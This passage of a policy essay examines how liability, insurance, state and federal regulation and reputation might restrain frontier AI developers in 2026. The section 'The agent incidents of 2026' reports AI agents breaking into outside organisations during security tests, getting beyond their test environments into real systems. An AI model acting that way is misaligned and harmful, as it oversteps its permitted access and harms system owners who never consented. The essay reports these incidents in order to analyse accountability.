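Insurers are more cautious. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three exclusions for general liability policies written by Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to finished products and completed work. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states.

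These exclusions first affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover will want its supplier to carry the risk. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit. Developers may therefore end up with some of the risk that insurers refuse.

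AI developers cannot easily pass their liability on to insurers. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, says the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in National Law Review, quotes Anthropic telling investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

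Insurance could still restrain developers on a small scale. Insurers often test a model before they price a policy, which amounts to a private audit, and they could refuse cover to a company whose model fails. This would restrain only developers that need insurance, and at present they can go without it because no law requires it and they have enough cash to pay most claims themselves.

### Could a court price a catastrophe?

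A lawsuit makes a company careful because it expects to pay for the harm it does. Legal scholars call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof", after an argument that Steven Shavell set out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company takes too little care, because it can lose no more than it owns:

*expected payment = p × q × the smaller of H and A*

Here p is the chance of the harm, q the chance that a court holds the company liable, H the size of the harm and A the value of the company. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, somewhat less than OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation in the fundraising that Bloomberg reported in September. Suppose also that the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and that a court would certainly hold the company liable. American transport regulators value a life at about $13 million, so a million deaths would come to about $13 trillion.

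| Size of the harm | Share the company could pay | Expected loss to society, per year | Expected payment by the company, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $13 trillion | 8% | $13 billion | $1 billion |

The company's bill stops growing beyond $1 trillion. On these figures, it would pay up to $1 billion a year to remove a risk that costs everyone else $13 billion. The real gap is probably wider, because q is below 1. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under that standard, a developer that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster would owe nothing. A catastrophe might also destroy the courts that would award damages.

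The formula leaves out motives other than money. Executives also do not want to die in a disaster, and that may influence them more than any court judgment. But they had this motive before any of them supported slowing down, and competition still kept them developing AI.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that nearly became uninsurable disasters, so that companies pay for the catastrophe in advance. Suppose that one such accident in a thousand would have become the $13 trillion disaster, and that the company could not pay $12 trillion of that. Each smaller accident would then carry an extra $12 billion in punitive damages. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the ordinary award, so if an accident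 did $10 million of damage, a court could usually add less than $100 million. Legislatures would have to change this rule for the proposal to work fully.

Some proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would let people sue them under federal product liability law. Since January, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, which matters now that agents act without instructions. Other proposals would protect developers. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield them from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published how their models work. Some industry officials want the government to backstop AI liabilities, which would relieve developers of the largest risks unless the government charged them for it. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable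 law in place, so it should not end ordinary negligence suits.

AI developers therefore face growing liability for harm to individual users, but almost none for the harms that would justify a limit on training. A joint suit by several dozen states, a large jury verdict or a requirement to carry insurance would increase the pressure from liability. An immunity law like the one that protects gunmakers would remove most of it.

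### Who could impose a stricter rule

State legislatures are the most active source of new rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills of every kind in 2025, of which 131 became law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had asked him to veto. But Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one, and a bill in Utah failed.

The Utah case shows that the White House will oppose even light regulation of AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but would not have restricted their models. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill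 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back. The result can't be attributed to AI alone, but opposing the White House on the subject evidently did not prevent him from winning.

Current state laws carry light penalties for developers the size of Anthropic. California's frontier AI law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount the company earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

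Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would restrain developers directly, but only in the European market, so a company could still train a model and sell it elsewhere. The Commission also has reason to hesitate, because in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

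The regulatory threat in Washington has grown since the November elections. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, including how the companies disclose safety incidents. Two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. But the incoming committee leaders are already arguing over who should handle AI, and some have lobbied against creating a special panel for it.

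Hearings can embarrass a company but cannot impose rules on it. To pass a law, Democrats would normally need four Republican votes in the Senate to end debate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

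The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI developers, but it may also relieve them of some state regulation. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had received an investigative demand from the agency, and an official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was examining the whole industry. In July, however, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws.

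The administration's other attempts at pre-emption have also stopped short of a statute. An executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and in a March framework the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to cancel state laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a House draft's three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

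### How this compares with 2009

Carmakers settled in 2009, when several routes to a stricter rule were open at once. AI developers also face several routes to stricter rules, but none is as far advanced.

| | Carmakers, early 2009 | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rule already written | Yes, by California, awaiting a federal waiver | None that limits training |
| States ready to adopt it | 13 besides California | States copy one another's disclosure duties |
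| Federal agency with power to impose limits | EPA, confirmed by the Supreme Court in 2007 | None |
| President | Favoured stricter rules | Rejects them |
| Industry's finances | GM and Chrysler on government loans | Anthropic has just raised $81 billion |

By a rough calculation, the threat of regulation is not yet strong enough to make a company give in. Suppose the chance of a real limit by the end of 2028 is 10% from Congress, 20% from a large state and 10% from the European Commission, and that the three are independent. The chance of at least one is then 35%, below the 42% threshold in the worked example of when a company gives in. These inputs are guesses, and a European limit would hurt less than an American one. Raising the state figure to 30% would bring the total to 43%, so a single serious bill in California could push it past the threshold.

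CCIA mainly complains that state rules differ, which is true. But carmakers accepted a stricter limit to escape their own patchwork of state rules, while AI companies have been able to ask for uniform rules in return for audits and reports. A federal law that sets only a floor would weaken this bargain, because companies would take on the new duties and still face different rules in different states.

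The regulatory threat is growing, but it is weaker than in 2009 and concerns disclosure more than restraint. It would strengthen if a large state limited release or training and the courts upheld the law, or if a president who favoured limits took office in 2029. Broad federal pre-emption of state laws would weaken it more than any other change. Developers that expect a stricter government have the same reason to settle early that Philip Morris had in 2001, when it preferred to have a Republican Congress write the law regulating it.

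### The agent incidents of 2026

Until this year, warnings about AI systems acting on their own were mostly predictions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that changed this. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its systems had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in by its Muse model on 5 August. On 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google acknowledged that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

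Most of these happened during security tests in which the models should not have been able to reach real systems, so they were partly failures of the companies' internal controls. They were still not harmless, because the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. In late September, AI agents also tried to break into a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute them to the company.

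OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back afterwards. The dates below come from the companies' posts and from reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India. The last row comes from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| What the company held back | Made public | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models close to release | 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | August | Until 28 August |
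| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier kinds of training | 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | By 25 September | Until it had more safeguards, with no date |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 28 September | Shelved |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | 30 November | January at the earliest |

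The companies made real sacrifices, particularly in shelving a finished model, a decision KTVU attributes to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. But each company set its own terms and could end the limit when it chose. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by the end of November OpenAI had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its High level for self-improvement. The September pause had therefore probably ended or left room for a great deal of work.

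Anthropic's latest delay looks least like a response to scandal. Amodei says no incident prompted it and that it will last longer if safety work is not far enough along by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the measures as experiments.

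The delay is also small next to the company's acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a six-week delay meant that the company lost a full six weeks of a year's progress, its models would still improve 1.77 times as fast as a year earlier (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The loss is probably smaller, because other research continues during the delay. METR's estimate is hard to check, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

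### Did anyone lose by it?

Any loss of customers was too small to show in revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, when most of the incidents became public. That was slower than in the previous quarter, but the slowdown has other likely causes. Axios reported at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August. Both OpenAI figures come from unnamed sources and may not measure the same thing.

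If anything, investors rewarded caution. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose early on the day it announced the delay and were up 15.9% by the close.

Staff are a more promising source of pressure, because few people can do this work and they can easily change employers. NDTV reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. People who had recently left AI companies also testified to New York's city council in October. Neither is evidence that staff are leaving in large numbers, and most of the employees who signed the July letter on pacing had stayed in their jobs.

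Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies often take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The practices that spread this way would also tend to be ones that help recruitment, which a slower product schedule may not do.

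The public was uneasy about AI before the incidents. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll shows that AI has become an election issue, but not how many voters want a limit on training. The question also covered data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills or noise.

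Reputational pressure has produced the fastest responses of the three, within weeks of each disclosure, but no lasting limit. Four companies have reported break-ins, so none stands out as careless and customers have no obviously safer alternative. A company can also blame a testing error and promise better controls. Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed standards that the companies would agree on among themselves, with no specific role for government, according to Diario TI. The chemical industry responded to the Bhopal disaster in much the same way.

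Nuclear utilities went further because another accident could have closed all their plants. AI developers would face similar pressure if an incident visibly harmed the public, or if a regulator could halt every company's models after one company's failure. Mandatory reporting would also help, because an incident that nobody hears about doesn't hurt a company's reputation. Google ended its four months of silence because a newspaper asked.
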